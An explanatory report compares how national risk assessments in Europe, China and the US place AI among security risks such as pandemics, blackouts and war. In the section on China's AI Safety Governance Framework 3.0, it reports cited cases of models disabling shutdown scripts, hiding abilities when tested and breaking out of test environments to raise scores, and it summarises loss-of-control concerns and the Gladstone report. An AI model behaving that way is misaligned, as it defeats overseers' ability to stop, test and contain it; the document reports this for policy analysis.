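The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS in German) has assessed disasters and emergencies since 2013, and its *Bericht zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026) is the fourth edition. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network of seven organisations, produced the Dutch ranking, the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022). Its members include the public health institute, the Clingendael foreign policy institute and both intelligence services.

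| | Switzerland | Netherlands | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | 2025, published in early 2026 | 2022 | 2026 |
| Entries | 44 hazards | More than 60 scenarios | 95 risks |
| Likelihood | Average years between events, or a plausibility rating for deliberate acts | Five-point scale, for "the coming years" | Five-point scale, over two or five years |
| Impact | 12 indicators, added up in Swiss francs | Damage to six national security interests | Seven dimensions |
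| AI | Part of a technology trend; not a hazard | Not one of the nine themes or among the leading scenarios; separate study | Chronic risk, without a score |
| Pandemic | Largest risk | One of the two highest impacts | Highest impact score, 5–25% likelihood |
| War | Largest damage of any hazard, but less plausible than other deliberate acts | Includes a scenario in which an EU member state is temporarily occupied | Position of an attack on the UK classified |
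| Power failure | Long shortage second, blackout fourth | Blackout notable, but outside the top nine | Highest impact score, 1–5% likelihood (2025 edition) |
| Climate change | Driver; drought is in the top five | Driver; heat and drought, wildfire and hurricanes are in the top nine | Chronic risk; floods and heatwaves have scores |

Pandemics rank near the top everywhere, and the Swiss and British estimates of their likelihood are similar. BABS expects its pandemic scenario about once in 30 years. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 16% over five years, in the middle of the British band. The scenarios differ in size. In the Swiss one, a quarter of the population catches the disease and 0.4% of those infected die, which would be about 9,000 people in a country of nine million. In the British one, up to half the population falls ill.

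Blackouts are harder to compare because the Swiss scenario covers several cantons for two to four days, while the British scenario is a national power outage. BABS expects the Swiss blackout about every 30 years too, which makes it look much more likely than the British one.

Switzerland is more open than the UK about the risk of war. In the 2025 edition, BABS added armed conflict to its public chart of deliberate threats. In the scenario, an authoritarian state attacks Switzerland from the air and temporarily occupies parts of it.

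### Switzerland: 44 hazards, none of them AI

None of the 44 hazards on the Swiss list is an event caused by AI. The closest is a cyber attack, in which attackers use several methods against public bodies and companies over months. The list has 16 natural hazards, 14 technical ones and 14 that BABS calls social, including pandemics and every kind of attack. Some scenarios are very specific, such as a meteoroid 20 metres wide exploding over a populated area, a poisonous weed spreading across farmland, and a two-week closure of the Rhine ports.

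BABS starts from a broad catalogue of hazards and selects those that matter most for civil protection at national level. An event qualifies if it has already caused a disaster in Switzerland, has caused great damage abroad and could happen in Switzerland, or has the potential to cause a disaster. The last criterion is wide enough to include AI, even without a past AI disaster. BABS uses it to include an attack with a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. It acknowledges that it has to rely on expert estimates for dirty bombs and solar storms because experience and statistics are lacking.

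Recent events strongly influence which hazards are added. The 2025 edition adds rockslides, flooding from torrential rain, and a shortage of natural gas. BABS links these additions to the threat of an energy shortage in the winter of 2022, heavy rain in several cantons in 2024, and the rockslides at Brienz and Blatten. It also bases its scenarios on known events as far as possible, while allowing for future developments, and Switzerland has had no AI event comparable to the Blatten rockslide.

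Timing is another reason AI is missing from the chart. The office updates the whole analysis every five years, and the current edition of its hazard catalogue dates from 2023. However, the office can add a hazard to the chart between editions once it has analysed that hazard, so AI could be added before 2030.

An AI entry would need a lot of detail, because BABS describes each hazard at three levels of intensity and scores the middle one, "large", so that experts can compare hazards on the same basis. In workshops of 7 to 20 people, experts each make their own estimate, then discuss the figures and agree on a value. About 265 people took part in the latest round, of whom 68% came from the public sector, 26% from business and only 6% from research.

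The experts estimate the damage on 12 indicators, including deaths, injuries, harm to ecosystems, economic losses and shortages of essential goods. BABS converts the damage into francs, counting each death as CHF 7.4 million. Dividing the total by the average number of years between events gives the expected damage per year. This is about CHF 8.8 billion for a pandemic and about CHF 260 million for a blackout, the fourth-largest risk.

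This lets us calculate how bad an AI accident would have to be to rank near the top. An accident that caused CHF 30 billion of damage would rank equal with the blackout if it happened, on average, about once every 115 years. Anyone making this comparison would have to justify both the damage and the frequency estimates.

Swiss experts would use a different procedure to assess a deliberate attack using AI. Like British experts, they consider the attackers' intentions and abilities, but they rate the attack's plausibility instead of giving a percentage. Attacks therefore appear on a separate chart, with no figure for expected damage per year. Armed conflict would do more damage than any other hazard on the list, but it is not ranked by overall risk.

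BABS does include AI in its outlook for the coming years, grouping it with robotics and biotechnology as "converging technologies" that bring opportunities and considerable risks. It says automation can make power grids and other critical infrastructure more resilient, but can also increase the danger of system-wide failures and targeted cyber attacks.

The outlook draws on *Trendanalyse Bevölkerungsschutz 2035* (2024), a study by the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich of 12 trends that will affect civil protection over the next five to ten years. One of them is "Big data and artificial intelligence". BABS then published a diagram of how strongly only five trends are likely to affect nine of its hazards, including pandemics, cyber attacks and armed conflict. The five trends are climate change, urbanisation, digitalisation, geopolitical polarisation, and unmanned systems and autonomous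 robotics. Digitalisation and robotics overlap with AI, but the diagram does not show how much AI itself matters to any of the nine hazards.

In Switzerland, the idea that AI might create a hazard of its own predates the current edition. In an article on the previous edition, Brem (2021) warned that current trends could produce new dangers, for example through the misuse of AI and autonomous systems such as drones. BABS now says similarly that trends in general make existing risks worse and lead to new ones. It adds that nobody can yet foresee where the changes will occur, which is the closest its outlook comes to giving a reason for waiting.

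This position is reasonable for a civil protection office. BABS uses its scenarios to train emergency managers, and a course on blackouts can obviously cover generators, fuel and communications. A course on "AI" would have nothing to cover until somebody specified an event. Yet the office has written scenarios for other dangers that Switzerland has never experienced, such as a smallpox attack, and an AI event is no harder to imagine. The stronger objection to an AI scenario is that the office would have to choose one of many very different events and might choose badly.

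The Swiss analysis also treats climate change only as a trend, but it has far more influence on the scores. When BABS revised its scenarios, it included climate effects expected over the next five to ten years. Those effects show up in hazards that have been on the list for years, such as drought, heatwaves and floods. A separate federal analysis covers climate risks up to 2060.

### The Netherlands: AI outside the ranking

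The Dutch analysts divide their scenarios among nine themes, including natural disasters, infectious diseases, cyber threats and critical infrastructure, but not AI. Experts scored each scenario for likelihood and for the damage it would do to six national interests: territorial, physical, economic and ecological security, social and political stability, and the international legal order.

The network reads the results in three ways. A flood from the sea and a pandemic like COVID-19 have the greatest impact. Wildfires, flu epidemics, hybrid operations by foreign states and collateral damage from cyber attacks are among the most likely. When the analysts consider impact and likelihood together, the top nine are:

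- heat and drought
- hurricanes, mainly a danger to the Dutch Caribbean
- wildfires
- a flu epidemic
- a pandemic
- trade disruption caused by production problems abroad
- problems with imports of fossil fuels
- Russian hybrid operations
- an attack on a cloud service provider

The analysts let policymakers decide which of the three readings should guide strategy. The choice would greatly affect where AI ranks. An AI catastrophe would be near the top of a list ordered by impact, whereas AI-assisted fraud or hacking would rank higher on a list ordered by likelihood, so a single "AI" entry could not represent both.

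The network scored the attack on the cloud provider even though it notes that experts sometimes cannot estimate the knock-on effects of a cyber attack well. RAND's researchers, by contrast, considered the evidence on AI too weak for a number. Scoring a scenario on a five-point scale is easier for experts than estimating a probability, so the Dutch method could probably handle an AI scenario with a good deal of uncertainty.

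The Dutch ranking's age is a bigger problem. The experts held their scoring sessions in January and February 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine also came after the sessions, but the ranking already covered that kind of danger because the analysts had included the temporary occupation of an EU country. The analysts had published their earlier comprehensive assessments in 2016 and 2019. In June 2026, the Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) confirmed that the 2022 analysis remained part of the government-wide framework.

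In the meantime, the two Dutch intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security (NCTV) released a study of AI in December 2024, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Strengthened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"). It covers AI in warfare, the use of language models by hackers, and Dutch dependence on large technology companies and on the countries that supply AI.

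The study uses the same six national interests as the ranking, the justice minister told parliament in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2024). Security Management's *AI versterkt bestaande dreigingen voor nationale veiligheid* reports the study's main conclusion that AI very probably strengthens existing threats. "Very probably" expresses confidence about the direction of a trend, not the likelihood of an event, so it can't be plotted beside the chance of a flood.

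The three bodies behind the study know the ranking well, since both intelligence services belong to the analysts' network and the National Coordinator commissioned the 2022 assessment. But their aim in 2024 was to give a broad public a detailed and balanced picture of what AI might do. TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation that also belongs to the network, has since published a study of AI safety, TNO (2026), which includes a set of AI safety scenarios and research on AI safety institutes in other countries.

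The Netherlands therefore has scoring scales, experts used to applying them, a list of interests to protect, and at least one set of AI scenarios. If those scenarios are specific enough, analysts could score them in the next national assessment. For now, the Dutch national risk analysis contains more about AI than the Swiss one, but the Dutch government has not officially ranked AI against risks such as flooding.

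### Shared methods, different lists

The British, Swiss and Dutch assessments all keep AI outside the main ranking, but their methods are related, so these are not three independent judgements. Switzerland's BABS modelled its procedure partly on those of the UK and the Netherlands, and drew on British and Singaporean practice for its plausibility ratings of deliberate attacks. Swiss officials also exchange methods with their counterparts through the OECD. All three assessments score specific scenarios, so a danger without an agreed scenario is hard to include in any of them.

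Smaller countries borrow methods but do not simply copy the entries. Switzerland used to have a scenario in which a data centre failed completely and lost all its data. BABS deleted it from the 2025 edition because officials saw cloud services as protection against such a loss, which made the scenario outdated, and because it mattered less for civil protection than other hazards. A few months later the UK added disruption to data infrastructure to its register. The Dutch had already ranked an attack on a cloud provider among their top nine risks.

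These disagreements suggest that countries would also differ over AI if they scored it. A country that runs its hospitals and payments on a few foreign AI services would be more vulnerable to a sudden failure than a country with alternatives.

### Finland, Estonia and Norway

The Finnish Ministry of the Interior's *National risk assessment 2023* (2023) covers relatively sudden incidents that force the authorities to depart from their normal work or even ask other countries for help. An AI failure that stopped bank payments overnight would meet that definition, but the gradual loss of jobs to AI would not. The ministry published the assessment in February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT.

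Estonia's risk assessment has a less restrictive design. The Government Office combines four parts: a description of the general environment and emerging risks, threat assessments, analyses by sector, and analyses by municipality. Officials compile the first part from opinion surveys, strategic documents and other public sources. They could list AI there as an emerging risk without writing a scenario for it. AI could also appear in the analyses of energy, health or finance, under the authority responsible for that sector.

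These rules determine how AI could enter the Finnish and Estonian assessments, but not how highly officials would rank it. An emerging risk described in the first part of Estonia's assessment would have no rank relative to a pandemic unless officials also assessed it in another part.

Norway's National Security Authority (NSM) publishes an annual risk report that draws on the intelligence services' threat assessments to advise public bodies and companies on protecting themselves against espionage, sabotage, terrorism and hybrid threats (NSM, 2026). The report covers only deliberate threats, so it does not show whether Norwegian officials consider AI a greater danger than a storm or a pandemic.

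### The European Union

EU law gives member states a common reason to assess their risks. Finland, for example, prepares its national assessment under the 2013 decision that set up the Union Civil Protection Mechanism, through which countries help one another in disasters. But combining the national assessments does not produce a European one. A failure at a company that serves all 27 member states could look manageable in each country's assessment and still leave the countries unable to give one another the help they expect.

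When the European Commission launched its Preparedness Union Strategy, its *Explanatory Memorandum to JOIN(2025)130* (2025) described EU crisis management as mostly reactive and said that an integrated assessment of risks, threats and their cascading effects was "missing". The strategy's key actions include a comprehensive EU assessment of risks and threats, planned for 2026. It is unclear whether officials have finished it.

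The European Commission says the strategy takes an all-hazards approach, so the assessment could compare AI with pandemics and war, as Congress asked American officials to do. But the aim of tracing cascading effects may favour treating AI as a cause of other crises. That approach can identify many connections between risks without ranking them.

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed EU reports and scientific publications and examined 47 risks, according to PreventionWeb's *Analysis of risks Europe is facing*. They paid particular attention to emerging risks and to unlikely events that would do great harm. BABS compared this list with its own and found that they largely match. It gave biodiversity loss and tsunamis as examples of what the European list adds. BABS didn't mention AI as a difference, but this is only weak evidence that the researchers did not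 treat an AI disaster as a separate risk, because BABS gave examples rather than a full list of differences.

EU governments also assess threats for foreign and defence policy, but this work is not the missing comparison. The Council of the European Union's *Common Understanding* (2026), dated 9 July 2026, assesses the EU's strategic environment and carries a marking that restricts its distribution. Two days later, the Austrian newspaper Kurier's *EU-Analyse nennt Russland „bedeutendste Sicherheitsbedrohung“* (2026) reported on an EU analysis, probably the same one, in which Russia is the most significant security threat and the United States, the EU's most important strategic partner, is changing its priorities. A ranking of hostile states can help ministers decide on defence spending, but it has no obvious place for a danger that nobody intends, such as a pandemic or an AI accident.

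## How does China place AI among its national security risks?

The Chinese government does not publish a matrix ranking AI against pandemics, war or floods, so outsiders have to infer its priorities from strategy papers, emergency plans, laws and the powers of different agencies. The top priority in these sources is the Communist Party's hold on power. Officials recognise AI as a security problem, and a standards committee working under the internet regulator has warned that AI could escape human control, but China's national emergency plan has no category for an AI disaster.

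### Political security comes first

Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, proposed a "holistic approach to national security" on 15 April 2014, at the first full meeting of the party's Central Commission for National Security. This approach covers much more than armies and borders. *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), a government white paper published in Chinese and English, deals with food and energy supplies, epidemics, terrorism, cyberspace, outer space and the deep ocean. Because the definition is so broad, the government can easily add a new technology to its security concerns.

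These fields do not have equal weight. In the official English text, the government describes its approach as "centered on the safety of the people, grounded in political security". Political security means preserving the party's leadership and the socialist system. The Diplomat (2025) concluded that the government strongly prioritises it.

The white paper lists AI among non-traditional threats, after extreme weather, terrorism and major epidemics. The government says that AI, quantum technology and biotechnology have brought "a host of unpredictable risks and challenges" and could reshape international security. The order of the list is not a ranking, and the government gives no likelihoods or death tolls. "Unpredictable" is close to "deeply uncertain", the term RAND's researchers used when they declined to put a number on AI risk.

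### AI in the national emergency plan

China's nearest equivalent to a Western risk register is probably its national emergency response plan, because it divides emergencies into types and gives each a lead agency. The party's Central Committee and the State Council (China's cabinet) issued a new version in February 2025 to replace arrangements from 2005. Xinhua, the state news agency, published the text in *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*.

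| Danger | Type of emergency | Lead agency |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Public health | National Health Commission |
| Flood or earthquake | Natural disaster | Ministry of Emergency Management |
| Industrial accident | Accident | Ministry of Emergency Management |
| Cyber or data security incident | Accident | The party's cyberspace office |
| Terrorist attack | Social security (public order) | Ministry of Public Security |
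| AI failure or loss of control | None named | None named |

The plan mentions AI safety once, in a list of subjects that ministries and local governments should monitor for early signs of an emergency. The list also includes the weather, infectious diseases, data security and unusual movements in financial markets. If an AI disaster happened, whichever agency handles its effects would probably lead the response. The cyberspace office, which also operates as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), would be the natural choice if AI agents broke into computer networks.

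Chinese officials grade natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies on a four-level scale, based on how much harm they do and how far they spread. Officials can use the scale to compare one flood with another, but not to judge whether floods are a greater danger than AI. Unlike the British matrix, the scale does not include likelihood.

The plan requires officials to raise the level of response decisively when they face an extreme event that is improbable, high-risk and outside normal experience. This rule could help in an unprecedented AI disaster, even if nobody had written a scenario for it.

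Local governments must also investigate, assess and register hazards, and regularly review public safety. They have to tell the public about these reviews only when they consider it necessary, so Chinese officials may have unpublished rankings.

*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026) reports that Miao Wei, a former industry minister, has called for an AI emergency system shared by several departments, with regular drills. Officials have a chance to act on this proposal because a new national round of revisions to emergency plans began in 2026, according to a notice from the Shanghai Emergency Management Bureau (2026).

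A national standard, *应急预案情景构建方法* (2025) ("Approaches to scenario construction for emergency plans"), took effect on 1 July 2026. Planners who follow it select and develop a scenario, list the tasks responders would face, and check whether they have the capacity to carry them out. British officials prepare for the entries in their register in a similar way. Planners could apply the same steps to an AI scenario, though it is unclear whether anyone has written one.

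### The five-year plan and Xi's speeches

China's legislature approved the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Five-year plans guide budgets and regulation across the government, so their treatment of AI matters more than a minister's passing remark.

aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, counted 30 mentions of AI in the plan. Much of this material is about using AI in industry, health care, education and government. On risk, the planners promise "a full-lifecycle AI risk management system", with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. That is the wording of EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation by a project on Chinese legal reform. The newsletter found that the language closely follows Xi's remarks to the Politburo,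 the party's top leadership body, in April 2025, so the idea has support from the top.

The planners put this promise in a chapter on developing the digital economy. The plan's four chapters on national security and public safety cover food, energy, debt, cyber security and industrial accidents but do not mention AI. In the first of these chapters, the planners place political security "at the top of the agenda". This arrangement suggests that they see AI risk mainly as something to manage while the industry grows. The evidence is not strong, however, because the first security chapter also promises more security capacity in "emerging fields", which could include AI. The only AI-related harms the planners name are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

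Observers disagreed about the plan's tone. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called it "remarkably subdued" compared with the success of Chinese AI companies. The newsletter aisafetychina compared the plan with the previous five-year plan and thought the government had clearly raised AI's status.

Xi gives development and safety equal weight in public. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he compared AI to a legendary swift horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to state broadcaster CCTV's *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026). The comparison offers no guidance for when officials have to choose between speed and safety.

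### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, is the best source for a detailed official list of AI dangers. The committee released *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on 9 September and has published a new version every September since.

The framework is voluntary guidance, but it has considerable official backing. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the CAC guided the project, and that contributors to version 2.0 included leading laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei. TC260 published version 3.0, as Xinhua reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) instead reported that "the Chinese government" had issued it, which makes the framework sound more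 like government policy than it is.

In the latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee divides the risks into three groups:

- Inherent risks come from the technology itself. Examples are false outputs, poisoned training data and models that break rules to complete a task.
- Application risks come from the way people use AI, and include unsafe robots, hijacked AI agents and automated cyber attacks.
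- Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, and the possibility that AI escapes human control.

The inherent risks also include foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software. These controls count as a security risk if security means protecting the country's development as well as preventing accidents, though a Western safety researcher would probably call them a trade dispute.

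### What changed between versions

Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, kept the first version's structure but had much more detail. Sheehan and Singer found that it discussed catastrophic risks in more depth and added new material on jobs. They also considered it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The committee warned that criminals could use such models to train malicious ones.

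TC260 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", in the English wording that Sheehan and Singer quote. Here "loss of control" means that dangerous knowledge reaches people who should not have it, such as terrorists who use an AI system to find it. One proposed remedy is to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of training data.

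The committee dealt separately with AI that people can no longer control. In an appendix on trustworthy AI, it advised developers to build in human control at critical stages so that people make the final decisions. It also proposed "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates, because it brought existential risks from AI into policy.

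Version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade AI risks by how capable the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A capable system that controls a power grid would presumably get a higher grade than a simple chatbot in one shop. Regulators in each sector are supposed to adapt the grades to their own field. The method is useful for deciding which AI systems need the strictest safeguards, but it covers only AI, so it cannot show whether AI is more dangerous than an epidemic.

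By version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, the committee could cite industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. It warns that such behaviour makes AI harder to interrupt and safety tests less reliable. In the preface, it also points to signs that AI is beginning to improve itself, and asks whether the pace and direction of progress could exceed human control. A separate appendix covers risk management for AI agents.

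### From guidance to binding rules

The framework influences what companies do mainly through later standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry out the framework. Standards for labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grading.

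A broader national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. China has no comprehensive AI law, but legislators included AI safety in a recent revision of the Cybersecurity Law. aisafetychina expects them to keep adding AI provisions to existing laws.

The rules are particularly strict about influence on the public. Before launching algorithms or models that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, companies must put them through a safety assessment and register them. In Shanghai Observer's *人工智能的四个“时代之问”中国如何作答* (2026), a law professor at Tongji University describes this requirement as part of China's effort to balance development and safety.

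### Real concern or a secondary one?

Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework's main audience was domestic, which suggests that its warnings about catastrophe are not mainly diplomatic. TC260 released version 2.0 at China's annual cybersecurity week, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting a week later. Chinese diplomats used the UN meetings to promote a different initiative, on spreading the use of AI. The framework had also already led to domestic standards, which would be unnecessary if it were meant only to impress foreigners. Some evidence does point to a diplomatic purpose, since TC260 published official English translations and linked the first version to China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a foreign policy proposal.

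The committee chose the domestic event again in 2026, and its warnings were more specific than before. This is good evidence that Chinese officials take extreme risks seriously, when combined with the mention of AI in the emergency plan and the promise of early warning in the five-year plan.

There is stronger evidence that these risks are not their first priority. Sheehan and Singer judged that, as of October 2025, control of politically sensitive content was the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and that the government gave more weight to development than to risk in both words and practice. In August 2025, the State Council (2025) set a target for more than 70% uptake of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. In the principles of version 3.0, TC260 supports research on shared norms for catastrophic AI risks but calls innovation the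 "first priority" in the same sentence.

Concerns about catastrophe and political control can also reinforce each other. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system outside human control would also be outside the party's control, so a government that puts political security first has an added reason to fear such a system. Regulators already require companies to test models before release if the models could sway public opinion. Requiring similar tests for weapons knowledge or resistance to shutdown would suggest that this fear is affecting policy.

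## What do national security strategies and commissioned threat reports say about AI?

In their security strategies, the American and British governments present AI mainly as a source of economic and military power. In 2026, US officials wrote more about keeping AI under control, chiefly in rules for their own armed forces and intelligence agencies. Gladstone AI, a small company, gave the gravest warning in a 2024 report that the US State Department commissioned but did not endorse.

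### Priorities instead of probabilities

Unlike a risk register, a security strategy starts with what the government wants. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) criticises earlier strategies as "laundry lists" and limits itself to core national interests. If such a document omits a danger, the government may think it unlikely or may just consider it someone else's responsibility.

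Threat assessments are closer to registers. The Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) covers the most serious threats to the country, mainly over the next year. But it states its forecasts in words such as "probably" and "almost certainly", without percentages. Most of the threats also come from groups or states with motives that intelligence agencies can try to uncover, such as drug cartels and hostile governments, rather than from accidents.

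National security strategies and commissioned threat reports can treat AI as a technology that countries compete for, a tool that an adversary uses, a source of accidents when it fails at its task, or a danger in itself if people lose control of it. The first two roles suit a strategy better because both involve a rival.

### The British strategy and defence review

The UK Government's *National Security Strategy 2025* has three parts: security at home, strength abroad, and "sovereign and asymmetric capabilities", which covers rebuilding the defence industry and depending less on other countries. When the Cabinet Office minister Pat McFadden launched the strategy, he listed AI with shipbuilding and nuclear power among the capabilities Britain should improve, according to the BBC's *UK must prepare for war scenario, government warns*. The government also wanted to "embed national security"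 in its AI plans, according to the Commons statement in Westminster Brief's *National Security Strategy*.

According to Parallel Parliament, an MP later asked what progress ministers had made on the AI agenda on page 12 of the strategy. The minister pointed to an earlier answer in which Narayan (2025), in *National Security*, had listed a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity, a "sovereign AI unit" with up to £500 million, and research through the AI Security Institute. Most of that is about gaining AI's benefits, though the institute also studies the risks.

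Three outside reviewers wrote the UK Government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), and ministers accepted all 62 of its recommendations. In his foreword, the defence secretary writes that whoever gets new technology to their armed forces quickest will win, and that drones, AI and autonomy complement the "heavy metal" of tanks and artillery. The reviewers expect military systems to make decisions "at machine-speed". According to the House of Lords Library, a central proposal of the review is an "integrated force" of people, conventional weapons, AI and autonomous systems.

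AI's speed is an advantage over an enemy, but it can also lead to accidents because it leaves people less time to notice a mistake.

In a statement published by the UK Parliament, a British minister accepted that AI risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The minister cited an international expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and added that nobody yet knew the full extent of those risks. The defence secretary's foreword gives a much narrower idea of what the government thinks about AI.

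### The American strategy and threat assessments

The White House mentions AI five times in its 29-page national security strategy. It lists five core interests abroad, the last of which is for American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, to "drive the world forward". The other four mentions concern cheap energy for AI, military research, the Gulf states' support for American AI, and investment in the Middle East. All five mentions are about building AI, selling it or staying ahead in it, and none is about accidents, AI-assisted attacks or systems that people cannot control.

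The intelligence agencies gave AI more attention four months later. Their 2026 assessment has a chapter on technology, which comes after the threats to the US homeland and before war, cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction. The part on AI takes up about one page of more than 30. Much of it concerns American leadership and China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030.

The same page contains two warnings with no equivalent in the White House strategy. The agencies consider it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". They also want careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before armed forces and intelligence services use AI widely. They do not describe a loss of control or estimate how likely it is.

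Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that AI was far more prominent in the 2026 US intelligence assessment than in those of 2024 and 2025. The 2025 edition mentioned Russian deepfakes but concentrated on Russia's use of AI in battle, particularly against drones, and on China's national AI strategy. The article's headline is overstated, however, because AI is not among the six top homeland concerns the agencies list for 2026: organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction.

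Coverage of AI as an adversary's tool has shrunk in some areas. In 2024, senior intelligence officials warned Congress about AI in election interference and propaganda. Defense One found no meaningful mention of either in the 2026 assessment or at the accompanying hearing, and noted that the Trump administration had since dismantled programmes against misinformation. The assessment's chapters on cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction do not mention AI, although its AI section briefly covers the use of AI in cyber operations and weapons design.

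Politics probably explains some of this. Tulsi Gabbard (2026), the director of national intelligence, told senators that the assessment followed an existing structure of priorities. A threat can therefore move up or down without new evidence about how dangerous it is. The same can happen in a risk register, but officials would have to change a published score.

Allied officials continue to raise concerns about AI propaganda. The day before the American hearing, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level", Defense One reported. Unlike the White House strategy, China's white paper lists AI itself among non-traditional security threats.

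The table compares the two American documents with a presidential memorandum on AI from June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

| Role of AI | Strategy, November 2025 | Threat assessment, March 2026 (AI section) | Memorandum, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | All five mentions | Main theme | Main theme |
| Tool of adversaries | None | Chinese competition; use in recent wars | Rivals' military AI is a reason to move faster |
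| Source of accidents | None | A warning about autonomy | Rules on testing and reliability |
| Danger in itself | None | A sentence on human control | Systems must be controllable, but no scenario in which control fails |

### The Gladstone report

Edouard and Jeremie Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone, began briefing US officials about AI in 2021. Many agreed the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. The brothers eventually found a State Department bureau that works on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In October 2022 it invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone, which had four staff, won the $250,000 contract.

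*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, security experts and staff at the leading AI companies. RAND's researchers relied on published studies. Interviews can reveal worries that employees would not publish, but readers cannot check what anonymous people said, and those most willing to talk may be more worried than their colleagues.

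Gladstone asked experts at AI companies to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Egan reports in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone acknowledged that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened that year, which is weak evidence against the 4% estimate and only slightly stronger evidence against the 20% estimate.

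The report concentrates on the weaponisation of AI, in which people use it to design or carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and on the loss of control over highly capable systems. Harris and colleagues thought that competition between companies made both dangers worse because it rewarded speed over safety. They warned that, in the worst case, AI could threaten humanity with extinction.

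They proposed five sets of measures:

- temporary safeguards within one to three years, including an observatory to track advanced AI and controls on the supply of chips
- training for officials, a system of early warnings, and contingency plans for specific scenarios
- government money for safety research, and technical standards
- a federal agency that would license advanced AI, with legal liability for harm and emergency powers
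- international law, with an international agency to check that countries comply

The most unusual part of the plan is a measure called the "AI breakout timeline", the time somebody would need to train a system from scratch to match the best existing one. If training takes a total amount of computing C and a group can obtain an amount R each month, it will need roughly C/R months. Regulators can lengthen that time by restricting access to chips, which lowers R. In Gladstone's example, the target was 18 months to match GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, even under worst-case assumptions. Officials would then have about that long to detect and stop a secret project.

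However, better algorithms reduce C. If they halve the computing required, regulators must also halve R to keep the same warning time. TIME reports that Gladstone recognised this weakness and conceded that computing controls might eventually become impractical. Gladstone suggested that the new agency could consider blocking publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, but accepted that this might be unworkable.

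The plan's most controversial recommendation was to make it illegal to train models above a set amount of computing power. Gladstone gave the example of a limit just above what companies had used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. It also recommended that authorities consider banning the release of powerful models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, possibly with prison sentences. Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the US government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the computing limit without some outside shock. He also wondered whether a ban on open models would just move their developers to Europe. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw "a lot of hype" in the report but also many real threats.

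The report states on its first page that its views are not those of the State Department or the US government. A department official repeated this to Egan, and a White House spokesperson pointed to President Biden's existing executive order on AI. Officials thought the question was worth paying $250,000 to study, but that doesn't mean they accepted the report's conclusions. Headlines that described a "government-commissioned" warning of extinction were accurate but easy to misread as the government's own view.

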